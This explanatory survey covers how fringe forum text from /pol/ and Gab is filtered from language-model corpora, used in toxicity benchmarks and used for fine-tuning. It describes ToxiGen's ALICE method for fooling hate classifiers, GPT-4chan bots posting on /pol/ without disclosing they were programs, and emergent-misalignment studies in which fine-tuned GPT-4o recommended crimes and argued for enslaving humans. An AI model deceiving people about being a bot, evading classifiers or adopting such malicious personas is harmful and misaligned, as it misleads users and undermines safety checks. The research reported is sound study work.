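The developers of Dolma, an open English corpus of 3 trillion tokens, published both the data and the filtering code. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, describe the main steps for web pages:

| Step | What the program removes | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Pages that score below 0.5 for English | 61.7% of the data |
| Duplicate pages | Repeated web addresses, then identical or empty documents | 53.2% of documents, then 14.9% of the rest |
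| Text quality | Text that does not look like normal prose | 15.2% of characters |
| Punctuation | Paragraphs that do not end in punctuation | 22.7% of characters |
| Toxicity | Sentences that score above 0.4 for hate or sexual content | 5.5–7.3% of the content |
| Personal details | Email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses | Masked in 0.02% of documents; another 0.001% removed whole |
| Duplicate paragraphs | Paragraphs that appear elsewhere | 18.7% of paragraphs |

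The percentages are shares of different totals, so they cannot be added together. The punctuation rule applies whether or not a post is hateful. It may remove a lot of forum text, since people often leave out the final full stop in a short post.

The simplest filter is a site blocklist, which excludes whole sites or communities. Dolma's developers included Reddit posts but excluded 26,123 subreddits. They combined several lists of banned subreddits and added any where users had marked more than 10% of posts as unsuitable for work. They also left out comments with fewer than three net upvotes or under 500 characters, and the length rule alone would exclude most brief insults.

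Some developers filter web pages with the same lists that schools use to block websites. One of these, UT1, has about 3.7 million entries for adult content, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). But a list of adult sites may not include political forums, and blocking 4chan's address does not block copies of its threads on other sites.

C4's developers removed every page that contained any word on a blocklist of "bad" words, originally made to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Dolma's developers did not apply this rule to the web pages they collected themselves, but they included C4 as one of their sources.

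In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recreated C4 with and without the word list. Filtering with the list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8%), and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that remained, because a long page has more chances to include a listed word.

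How much /pol/ text the filter removes would therefore depend on how a developer divides it into documents. Suppose a word list matches 12% of posts, the rate Hine and colleagues found with their own list. If each post is a document, 88% of posts pass. If each thread is a document, a thread of 40 posts, about the average length, has only a 0.6% chance of passing (0.88^40). In practice more threads would pass, because hate words are probably concentrated in some threads, but the filter would still remove far more text than if each post were a document.

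Dolma's developers trained two small classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, on comments that Jigsaw had released. The classifiers score each sentence separately, and only sentences above the cut-off are removed, which keeps the rest of a long page when one sentence is offensive. But like Perspective, the classifiers cannot use the surrounding text, so they may miss a sentence that is hateful only in context.

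With a cut-off of 0.4, the toxicity classifiers removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content, and with a cut-off of 0.0004, they removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Small test models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on standard tests, but the developers chose 0.4 because they needed enough text to reach their target of 2 to 3 trillion tokens. The different filters mostly removed different text, so a stricter toxicity filter would have greatly increased the total amount removed. The amount of hateful text in a corpus can therefore depend partly on how much text its developers need.

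**Personal details.** Language models can repeat personal details from their training text. Dolma's program searches each page for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. It replaces them with a marker if there are five or fewer, and removes the page if there are more. It does not search for names or street addresses, so a doxing post could lose the victim's phone number but keep their name and address. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) estimates that C4, an older corpus, contains 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers.

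### What filters wrongly remove

Dodge and colleagues examined a random sample of 100,000 documents that C4's word list had removed. They used a program to group the documents by topic, and only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of this small sample was offensive or sexual, but a developer who used the list would also lose many ordinary discussions of gay people's lives.

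The list also removed some dialects much more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets to assign each document to the variety of English it most resembled:

| Variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

After filtering, African American English made up only 0.07% of C4's documents. These figures describe the language of a document, not its author's race. Some of the gap may also come from the method, because the model may have treated certain blocklisted words as signs of African American English. If so, it would have been more likely to assign pages with those words to the dialect, and the blocklist would have removed all of those pages. The gap is still very large, and Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop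 using word blocklists on web text.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a person's gender or origin. The filters were a refined version of the Hatebase word list, the word list used for C4, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT. HateBERT's developers had trained it on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse, so fringe text can help build filters as well as be removed by them.

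C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. The Hatebase list has no slurs aimed at transgender people, so it flagged 3.5% of sentences about them, compared with 5.7% of those about people who are not transgender.

These percentages look high because the researchers calculated them only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. C4's list accounts for more of the flags on some groups than on others, but the percentages don't measure how much of all the text about each group a developer would lose.

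Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove them. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. One of these was a medical explanation of how people examine warts, which only Dolma's classifier had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the 88.5% doesn't estimate how often filters are wrong in general. The students also weighed the harm of removing each sentence against the harm of keeping it, so they might have kept a sentence they considered offensive.

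### What hateful text gets through

The same filters miss a lot of hateful text. Luccioni and Viviano found that the word list picked up racial slurs, while HateSonar also picked up debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories.

Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrail models, which developers use to block harmful requests and answers, on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, to find text the filters had missed. One of these models, MD-Judge, classed 2,948 of the sentences (just over 1%) as toxic or demeaning to a group. The true number could be higher or lower, because MD-Judge makes errors and the students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that guardrail models flagged.

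Some of the disagreement is about where political opinion ends and hate begins. One sentence claimed that the Democratic Party was using asylum to bring in huge numbers of foreigners in a drive for votes. All three guardrail models flagged it, and none of the filters did. One student warned that removing it would mean losing a political point of view. As with posts about deportation, whether this counts as a filtering error depends on the definition of hate speech.

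A stricter cut-off would catch more hateful text, but it would also remove more harmless text. This trade-off could be worse for /pol/ than for ordinary web pages, because its users write in slang and invent code words. None of these researchers ran a full pipeline on posts from Gab or /pol/ to see how much would remain. A filter built around slurs would probably remove the crudest posts and leave many of the conspiracy theories.

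## Fringe text as a test for language models

Researchers also use posts from Gab and /pol/ to test language models. They measure how well a model predicts the posts and how accurately it identifies the hateful ones. In other tests, researchers try to provoke models into writing toxic text, although the best-known of these tests use material from elsewhere on the web.

### Perplexity and the Paloma benchmark

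Paloma is a benchmark that measures how well language models predict many kinds of English text and computer code. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (*A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, 2023) sampled 16 existing sources and divided them into 546 domains, such as Wikipedia articles about visual arts or a subreddit for advice on building computers. Three of the sources are fringe communities: /pol/ posts collected by Papasavva and colleagues, Gab posts collected by Zannettou and colleagues, and posts from the "manosphere", a group of forums that share a masculinist ideology. Each supplies about 2 million of the benchmark's 124 million tokens.

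The main measure is perplexity. A program runs a model over a text and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With T as the number of tokens, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of ln p(token | earlier tokens))

An average of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, and an average of 3.4 gives about 30. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect score is 1.

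Scores are comparable only if the models divide text into tokens the same way, because a model with a larger vocabulary has more options at each step. When vocabularies differ, Magnusson and colleagues use bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. A model can also get a misleadingly low score by memorising the test text, so Magnusson and colleagues removed training documents that shared a paragraph with the benchmark, ignoring very short paragraphs.

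### What the fringe scores show

Magnusson and colleagues trained six models of the same size, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus. Three of the corpora (C4, mC4 and RefinedWeb) came only from Common Crawl. The others (Dolma, the Pile and RedPajama) also included sources such as books and academic papers.

The benchmark's headline figure combines most of the text but leaves out the three fringe sources because toxicity is prevalent in them. The researchers do not explain further, but one good reason to exclude these sources is that the figure would otherwise improve whenever a model got better at predicting hateful posts, which does not clearly make it a better model. The researchers also left out code because they had no reliable way to remove copies of it from the training data.

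The models trained only on Common Crawl did worse on the main measure, and they sometimes failed badly on unfamiliar formats. The way a text is prepared can affect perplexity more than its subject does. One of these models had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers that still contained typesetting code, but only 14 on a similar set processed differently.

The researchers tested each Gab post separately but joined the posts in each /pol/ thread into one document. Perplexity was high on Gab and lower on /pol/ and the manosphere forums, and it closely tracked average document length, with longer documents scoring lower. A model has almost no context at the start of a short post, but deep in a thread it can use the earlier posts, which supply the topic, the slang and often the exact words that the next poster will repeat. Each /pol/ post also began with a header in the same format, which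 was probably easy to predict. The scores therefore don't show that the models were more familiar with /pol/ than with Gab.

Comparing different models on the same source avoids this problem. In an appendix, the researchers correlated the six models' ranking on each source with their rankings on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. The correlations for /pol/, the manosphere forums and Dolma's own test text are identical on all eight, so the models almost certainly ranked in the same order on all three. The ranking on /pol/ therefore added no information to the ranking on Dolma's text, which is a mixture of web pages, books, papers, code, Wikipedia and Reddit. The correlations for Gab were different, possibly because its posts are so short. With only six models, neither result is strong evidence about other corpora.

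The researchers also tested three sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, and the larger models had lower perplexity on every domain. A developer can therefore lower a model's perplexity on /pol/ by making the model larger, without adding posts from the board to its training data.

### What a low score means

Low perplexity on /pol/ means that a model predicts the board's language well, not that it endorses the board's views. A moderator who has read the board for years could also finish many of its sentences, and a model that detects hate speech may need the same familiarity.

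A low perplexity is also a poor measure of how readily a model produces such text unprompted. For most of the tokens in a long thread, the model has already been given part of a /pol/ discussion and only has to continue it. Suppose two models continue /pol/ threads equally well, but the second is 1,000 times less likely to start one. Over a passage of 2,000 tokens, this adds 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) to the second model's total negative log-probability, or about 0.0035 per token. If the first model's perplexity is 20.09, the second's is 20.16, so the test would barely distinguish them. In a Gab post of 20 tokens, the same difference would raise perplexity from about 20 to 28.

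Another reason for caution is that post-training can teach a model to refuse requests for racist text without removing its ability to predict the next word of a racist post.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether a model has learned a board's slurs. Magnusson and colleagues found that 5% of one Pythia model's vocabulary accounted for roughly half of its total error, because common words appear so often. A model could learn dozens of rare slurs with almost no change in its score. It could also get worse at some words while improving overall. The largest Pythia model they tested predicted between 8.5% and 32.1% of vocabulary items less well than a smaller one, depending on the source. They suggest measuring how well models predict particular words, which would be a better test of whether a model knows /pol/ slang.

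### Two hate speech datasets from Gab

Gab is the source of two widely used collections of posts that people have labelled for hate speech. They differ in how the researchers chose the posts:

| | Gab Hate Corpus | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 27,665 from Gab | 11,093 from Gab and 9,055 from Twitter |
| Selection | Random sample | Posts containing listed words |
| Labellers | 18 people, at least three per post | 253 paid online workers, three per post |
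| Main labels | Human degradation, calls for violence | Hateful, offensive, normal |
| Share labelled hateful | About 9% | 47% of Gab posts, 8% of Twitter posts |

In *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) based their labels on legal definitions, earlier hate speech research, and work in psychology and sociology. They also recorded which groups a post targeted and how it framed its message. According to *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), their definition covers language that dehumanises people, attacks their dignity, incites violence or supports a hateful ideology such as white supremacy.

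The 9% figure is useful because *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), an early study that used the corpus, calls it a random sample of Gab. That rate is about 13 times the 0.7% that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, whereas hate words were only 2.4 times as common on Gab. The definitions and years differ, but this is further evidence that counting slurs understates the gap. However, 8.3% of the posts for training classifiers were hateful, compared with 23.5% of the posts for testing them. A purely random split would not produce such a difference, so the researchers may have chosen some of the test posts in another way.

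The labellers often disagreed. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) appears to put their agreement at only 0.25, where 1 is perfect. Some researchers treat the disagreement as information rather than error. Because the corpus keeps each labeller's answers separately, *Dealing with Disagreements* could train a model to predict those answers instead of a single majority answer. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) also uses the corpus to study models that take several points of view into account.

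Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected the *HateXplain* posts by searching for words from several lists of hateful and offensive terms, so the 47% doesn't estimate how much of Gab is hateful. Agreement on the labels was 0.46, higher than for the Gab Hate Corpus, but the three workers each chose a different label for 919 posts, which the researchers left out of their analysis.

The workers also marked the words that led them to call a post hateful or offensive, usually five or six words in a post of about 23. These marks let researchers check whether a classifier relies on the same words as people. On one of the main measures, the most accurate classifier in the original study matched people's choice of words less closely than a simpler one did. Training classifiers on the marked words made them somewhat better at separating toxic from normal posts that mentioned the same group.

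### How well classifiers do on these posts

The best classifier that Mathew and colleagues tested in 2020 labelled 69.8% of posts correctly. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a post's platform often predicts its label. About 88% of the hateful posts came from Gab, and 74% of the normal ones came from Twitter. A program that called every Gab post hateful and every tweet normal would be right about 57% of the time. Classifiers don't see which site a post came from, but they can learn to recognise each site's style.

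Accuracy had barely changed by 2025. The new classifier in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) matched the human labels on 68.9% of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed the 597 mismatches and considered 335 of them problematic. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled hateful had no clear target.

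If the classifier was right in all 335 cases, its true accuracy would be 86.4%. That figure is probably too high, because a doubtful human label does not make the classifier's answer correct, and the reviewers did not check posts where the classifier and the workers might have made the same mistake. Still, the review suggests that labelling errors and real disagreement now limit scores on HateXplain, so a classifier with a higher score may only be better at copying the workers' habits.

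Researchers still use the dataset. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) tests a new classifier on it for accuracy, bias and how well its explanations match people's. But the Gab posts in both collections date from 2019 or earlier, so good results on them would not show that a classifier understands newer slang. The collections are also public, so a recent language model may have trained on the posts and their labels.

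Hakimi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's labels for which German TikTok comments were anti-immigrant often differed from people's. The study covers a different language and a narrower subject, so its result doesn't predict how well GPT-5.2 would do on Gab.

### RealToxicityPrompts

For the RealToxicityPrompts test, Gehman and colleagues prompted language models with the first halves of sentences to see what the models would write next. They took the sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored each full sentence's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective and chose 25,000 from each quarter of that scale, because a random sample would have contained few toxic ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, about 22,000 of the half-sentence prompts were toxic on their own and 77,000 were not.

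The model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores the results. One measure is the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. The other is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation is toxic:

| Model | After non-toxic prompts | After toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
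| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web style | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 44% | 82% |

GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for about half of the harmless prompts, which does not mean that half of its continuations were toxic. If every continuation had the same chance of being toxic, a rate of 2.7% would be enough to produce this result. Such a rate could still be a serious problem in a product that millions of people use.

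The prompt strongly influenced how toxic the output was. CTRL lets users choose a style, and its Wikipedia style made its text much less toxic when it had no prompt but made little difference when it had one. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a later and larger model, also reports that the toxicity of its continuations closely followed that of the prompts. Some harmless prompts could also lead to toxic text, such as those that ended with an opening quotation mark or the words "full of". Every model, including versions of GPT-2 that the researchers had tried to make less toxic, wrote something that scored at least 0.9 for toxicity in response to each of 327 prompts.

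Banning a list of offensive words reduced GPT-2's rate after non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic web pages reduced it to 23%, while training on toxic pages raised it to 77%. PPLM, a method that adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, had the lowest rate, 17%, but it was so slow that the researchers generated only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If the chance of a toxic continuation was the same for every prompt, 25 continuations would have produced a rate of about 37%, worse than training on non-toxic pages.

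The scores also depend on Perspective. Three of the researchers judged samples and agreed with it on 88% of web documents but only 80% of texts written by GPT-2. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored these prompts and found that the version of Perspective matters too.

### ToxiGen

Gehman and colleagues acknowledged that Perspective may overlook subtle prejudice. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) set out to collect examples of such prejudice in *ToxiGen*, a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 groups, including Black people, Jews, Muslims, women and people with disabilities. About half are meant to be hateful and half harmless, and 98.2% contain no slurs or swearing.

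GPT-3 wrote the statements. The researchers first collected example sentences about each group, taking the harmless ones from news articles and blogs and the hateful ones from Reddit and hate forums. They showed GPT-3 a set of examples, had it write a similar sentence, and added the best results to the examples. By the end, they had 20 to 50 examples of each kind for each group. The process also tested GPT-3, showing that a few example sentences were enough to get hateful text from it without asking directly.

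Classifiers often treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate. They could learn this from one earlier dataset, in which more than 93% of the posts that mentioned Jews were toxic. ToxiGen helps prevent this by including equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements about each group, so a group's name doesn't indicate whether a statement is hateful.

For about 5% of the statements, the researchers used ALICE, a method designed to fool a classifier. At each step, ALICE combines the probability GPT-3 gives the next word with the score the classifier would give the sentence. After hateful examples it favours words that make the sentence look harmless to the classifier, and after harmless examples it favours words that make it look toxic. In a small comparison, 26.4% of the ALICE statements fooled the classifier, compared with 16.8% of ordinary ones. ALICE also made the hateful statements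 milder, with an average human rating of 2.97 out of 5 instead of 3.75.

ToxiGen's main weakness is its labels. A statement counts as toxic if GPT-3 wrote it after hateful examples, whatever it says. Of the statements labelled toxic in the same comparison, people judged only 67.7% of the ordinary ones and 40.3% of those written with ALICE to be harmful. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, about a third of the statements labelled toxic are mislabelled. The labels for harmless statements were much more reliable, at over 90%. A separate test set of 792 statements, which people checked with fairly good agreement (0.64), is a safer basis for comparing classifiers.

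Later researchers have worked around the problem of wrong labels. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch, used 20,000 hateful and 20,000 harmless statements, and included only those where a classifier's score strongly supported the original label. This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the hard-to-classify statements that ToxiGen was meant to supply.

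Training on ToxiGen helped classifiers detect subtle hate, but mostly in text that resembled ToxiGen's. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured the chance that a classifier would score a random toxic text above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. For HateBERT, the classifier that ALICE was designed to fool, training raised this chance from 57% to 96% on the human-checked ToxiGen statements. On three collections written wholly or partly by people, it rose only from 47–60% to 66–71%, so HateBERT had probably learned, in part, to recognize GPT-3's writing style.

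### What these tests miss in current models

Both tests suit base models better than current chatbots, which usually treat the text as a message to answer. Given half a sentence from RealToxicityPrompts, a chatbot may ask what the user meant or finish the sentence politely. A low score would then show that the chatbot handles sentence fragments well, but not how it responds when someone asks for a racist joke, claims to need one for a novel, or spends an hour trying to persuade it not to refuse.

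Length is another limitation. A continuation of 20 tokens can contain an insult but is too short for an argument. A chatbot could defend an antisemitic conspiracy theory for several pages without using a rude word, and neither test would detect it. ToxiGen does include hateful text without rude words, but only as single statements, most of them under 150 characters.

Neither test is a good measure of how a model responds to text from /pol/. RealToxicityPrompts uses text from ordinary web pages, and ToxiGen was designed to avoid slurs, while posts on /pol/ often combine slurs, in-jokes and replies to earlier posts. A model could pass both tests and still write a hateful reply when a user pastes in a /pol/ thread and asks for the next post.

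## Models fine-tuned on /pol/ and similar text

Fine-tuning a language model on /pol/ posts makes it write like the board's users. It is much less clear whether such training also changes how the model behaves elsewhere, such as when someone asks it for medical advice. GPT-4chan, the best-known model of this kind, was partly a prank and did not settle that question. Most of the evidence on wider changes in behavior comes from models that researchers trained on bad advice and insecure code.

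### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open base model, on the 3.5 years of /pol/ posts that Papasavva and colleagues had released. He trained it for one epoch, or a single pass through the data, according to the model's documentation, ykilcher's *GPT-4chan*.

Kilcher also had the model post on /pol/ without telling users that a program was writing. Nine bots made about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, which he put at more than 10% of the board's posts that day, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). That share is plausible, since the board averaged about 96,000 posts a day in 2019. When users worked out what was happening, he adjusted the bots and had them post again, according to *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022). The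 bots wrote over 30,000 posts in all.

*‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that users started threads about the mysterious poster, and that some suspected a government agent or a team. Others doubted that a bot could reply so sensibly. Readers could recognize the bots' posts across threads by their Seychelles flag, even though poster IDs change. Blank posts eventually gave the bots away. People on /pol/ sometimes post a picture without text, and the model had learned to leave the text empty but could not add a picture. After Kilcher removed the bots, users kept accusing one another of being bots.

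Kilcher originally planned a paper treating the experiment as a kind of Turing test, according to The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine. The test would have been easy to pass because posts on /pol/ are short, their authors are strangers, and odd remarks are normal there.

It is unclear how hateful the bots' posts were. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's download page, KCramer described giving the public demo four harmless tweets. Three of the replies were unacceptable, including one that was a slur for Black people and another that turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. She guessed that about 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic, but four trials are too few to support any estimate. If the bots had matched the board's averages, about 11,000 of 30,000 posts would have scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective, and about 3,600 would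 have contained a hate word. Kilcher told Vice that his bots' posts were among the mildest on 4chan.

### The dispute over the bots and the download

Kilcher uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so anyone could download it. Critics objected to both the upload and the bots.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an Australian medical researcher who works on AI safety, saw nothing wrong with training a model on 4chan posts and testing it. She objected that Kilcher had used the bots to experiment on people without their consent, on a forum with many teenage users. She argued that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. She proposed controlling access to the model the way medical researchers control access to sensitive data, by having applicants describe their project and sign an agreement first.

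Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first left the model up. His reasons were that Kilcher had clearly warned people about it, that Hugging Face had switched off the tool for trying it in a browser, and that researchers could learn from it. Users replied that the company should not leave the model freely available while it built a way to restrict access. Hugging Face rushed out that feature by 7 June and soon blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

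Kilcher described the project to Vice as "a prank and light-hearted trolling" and said he was not an academic. He said that nobody on /pol/ had suffered from seeing more of what they already read there. He repeatedly asked critics to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan had caused and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words could not have caused. He had not released the code for the bots, and he said the model was hard to aim at a particular target.

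The Gradient replied that a finished model saves work for anyone who wants to automate abuse. The project had taken Kilcher about three months, so the model did save others work, although the training data and GPT-J were public and a determined person could have repeated the project. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was foreseeable, so critics did not have to wait for an example.

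Kilcher's demand for evidence of harm answers the complaint about the download better than the complaint about consent. Whether the download was dangerous depends on what new things it let people do. But deceiving people in an experiment can be wrong even if none of them is harmed.

On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University published an open letter condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. It had 360 signatures by 5 July. Liang and Reich accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but called Kilcher's use of the bots irresponsible. Papasavva and Zannettou, who had helped create the dataset, signed the letter. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called the campaign against a single independent researcher "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Vee asked whether the people who published the dataset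 and the tools shared responsibility. She also doubted that there was one "AI community" whose rules could bind everyone able to train a model at home.

### The TruthfulQA result

Kilcher also claimed in his video that fine-tuning on 4chan "leads to a more truthful model". His evidence was that GPT-4chan had scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on the TruthfulQA test.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to measure how often language models repeat popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They tested their first questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 that they expected some people and models to get wrong. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they had learned common human errors more thoroughly.

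In one multiple-choice version, each question has one correct answer, and the model chooses the option to which it gives the highest probability. Random guessing would score 22.6%, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). GPT-4chan scored 22.5%. With 817 questions, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so GPT-4chan did no better or worse than random guessing.

GPT-J and GPT-3 had scored below chance because the misconceptions led them to choose wrong answers. The Gradient suggests that fine-tuning made GPT-4chan forget some of these misconceptions and answer more randomly, which raised its score. If so, fine-tuning GPT-J on strings of random characters might have raised its score just as much.

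GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers, though the scoring may have helped. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it makes no false statement, so "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks both qualify. A model that often went off topic could therefore score well. The best version of GPT-3 in their study gave truthful answers to 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. According to The Gradient, an automatic judge scored GPT-4chan's answers and may have been unreliable on such unusual text.

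A habit of denying statements could have the same effect. Kilcher said that the model had captured the "deep distrust of any information whatsoever" in most /pol/ posts. Many TruthfulQA questions can be answered correctly by denying a false belief, such as that coughing stops a heart attack or that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A model that denied every claim, true or false, would get these questions right, but it would also deny that vaccines work and that the Holocaust happened.

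Lin and colleagues also wrote questions in the same form about ordinary facts, which could help test this explanation. Larger models do better on these questions. A more truthful model should do at least as well as GPT-J on both sets, while one that merely denies things should do worse on the ordinary facts. Without this comparison, we cannot tell from the scores whether GPT-4chan was denying claims or giving irrelevant or random answers. The multiple-choice result does show that it did not reliably pick out the truth.

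Kilcher told Vice that his results had "exposed weaknesses in current benchmarks". This claim is better supported, and Vee considered it a legitimate contribution to research.

Fine-tuning on forum posts has instead lowered the TruthfulQA scores of more recent models. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or on the same amount of text from Reddit. Scores fell by similar amounts in both cases. Recent models usually start well above chance, so if fine-tuning on forum posts makes answers more random, it would lower their scores, just as it would have raised GPT-J's.

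### Later 4chan models

Hobbyists have continued to make 4chan models, but not all of them used /pol/. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray announced GPT4chan-8B and GPT4chan-24B, which were trained mostly on 2023 posts from other 4chan boards. Despite their names, neither model is evidence of what training on /pol/ does, because the data contains no posts from that board.

v2ray fine-tuned the larger model from Mistral's Small 24B base model for about five epochs, according to *GPT4chan 24B*. The reported settings imply roughly 51,000 training examples per epoch. v2ray wanted to chat with an imitation of 4chan without visiting the site, and suggested that researchers could use the models to study how people post there.

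Another model, *ChanMalion*, is an equal blend of a GPT-J model trained on 4chan and one called Pygmalion-6b. It scored 27.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would get 25%. GPT-J was already weak by later standards, so the score doesn't show how much knowledge, if any, the 4chan training removed.

### Emergent misalignment

A language model trained on toxic text readily produces toxic language in response to ordinary prompts, as Gehman and colleagues found when they trained GPT-2 further on toxic web pages. It would be a broader change if a model began to give dangerous advice or recommend crimes, even in polite language.

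In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a change of this kind after fine-tuning OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, and even argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with other kinds of bad answers. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on the different sets of answers.

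They tested each copy with 44 questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. One copy was trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones.

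When the researchers mixed good and bad answers in the training data, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong or 75% of the code answers were insecure.

### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to be active on a particular kind of text. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They gave GPT-4o the 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and picked out the roughly 1,000 features whose average activity rose most.

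A feature could become more active without causing the bad answers, so the researchers tested the candidates with activation steering. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and steering pushes the activity along it while the model writes:

new activity = old activity + strength × feature direction

A positive strength adds more of the feature, and a negative one subtracts some. The researchers limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They found ten features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and made misaligned copies behave better when subtracted.

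They called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responded strongly to role-play prompts meant to get around a chatbot's rules. Several of the other nine features were connected with sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a helpful one, so training on it strengthens the malicious character, including its other habits. The toxic persona feature grew more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, too few for the test questions to detect any misalignment, so developers might be able to use the feature as an early warning.

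The damage was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the misalignment had come from training on code.

The OpenAI researchers did not trace the "toxic persona" feature to 4chan or train a model on the site's posts. Fine-tuning on /pol/ posts could plausibly strengthen the feature, because abuse and sarcasm are common on the board.

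### Whether human-written text has the same effect

Nearly all the text in these experiments came from language models, whereas people wrote the posts in the /pol/ dataset. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human-written text, and found broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested human-written text more directly in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' test answers were misaligned. They then looked for features behind this behaviour. Steering Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the models, along a feature they named "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" made 62% of its answers misaligned without harmful fine-tuning.

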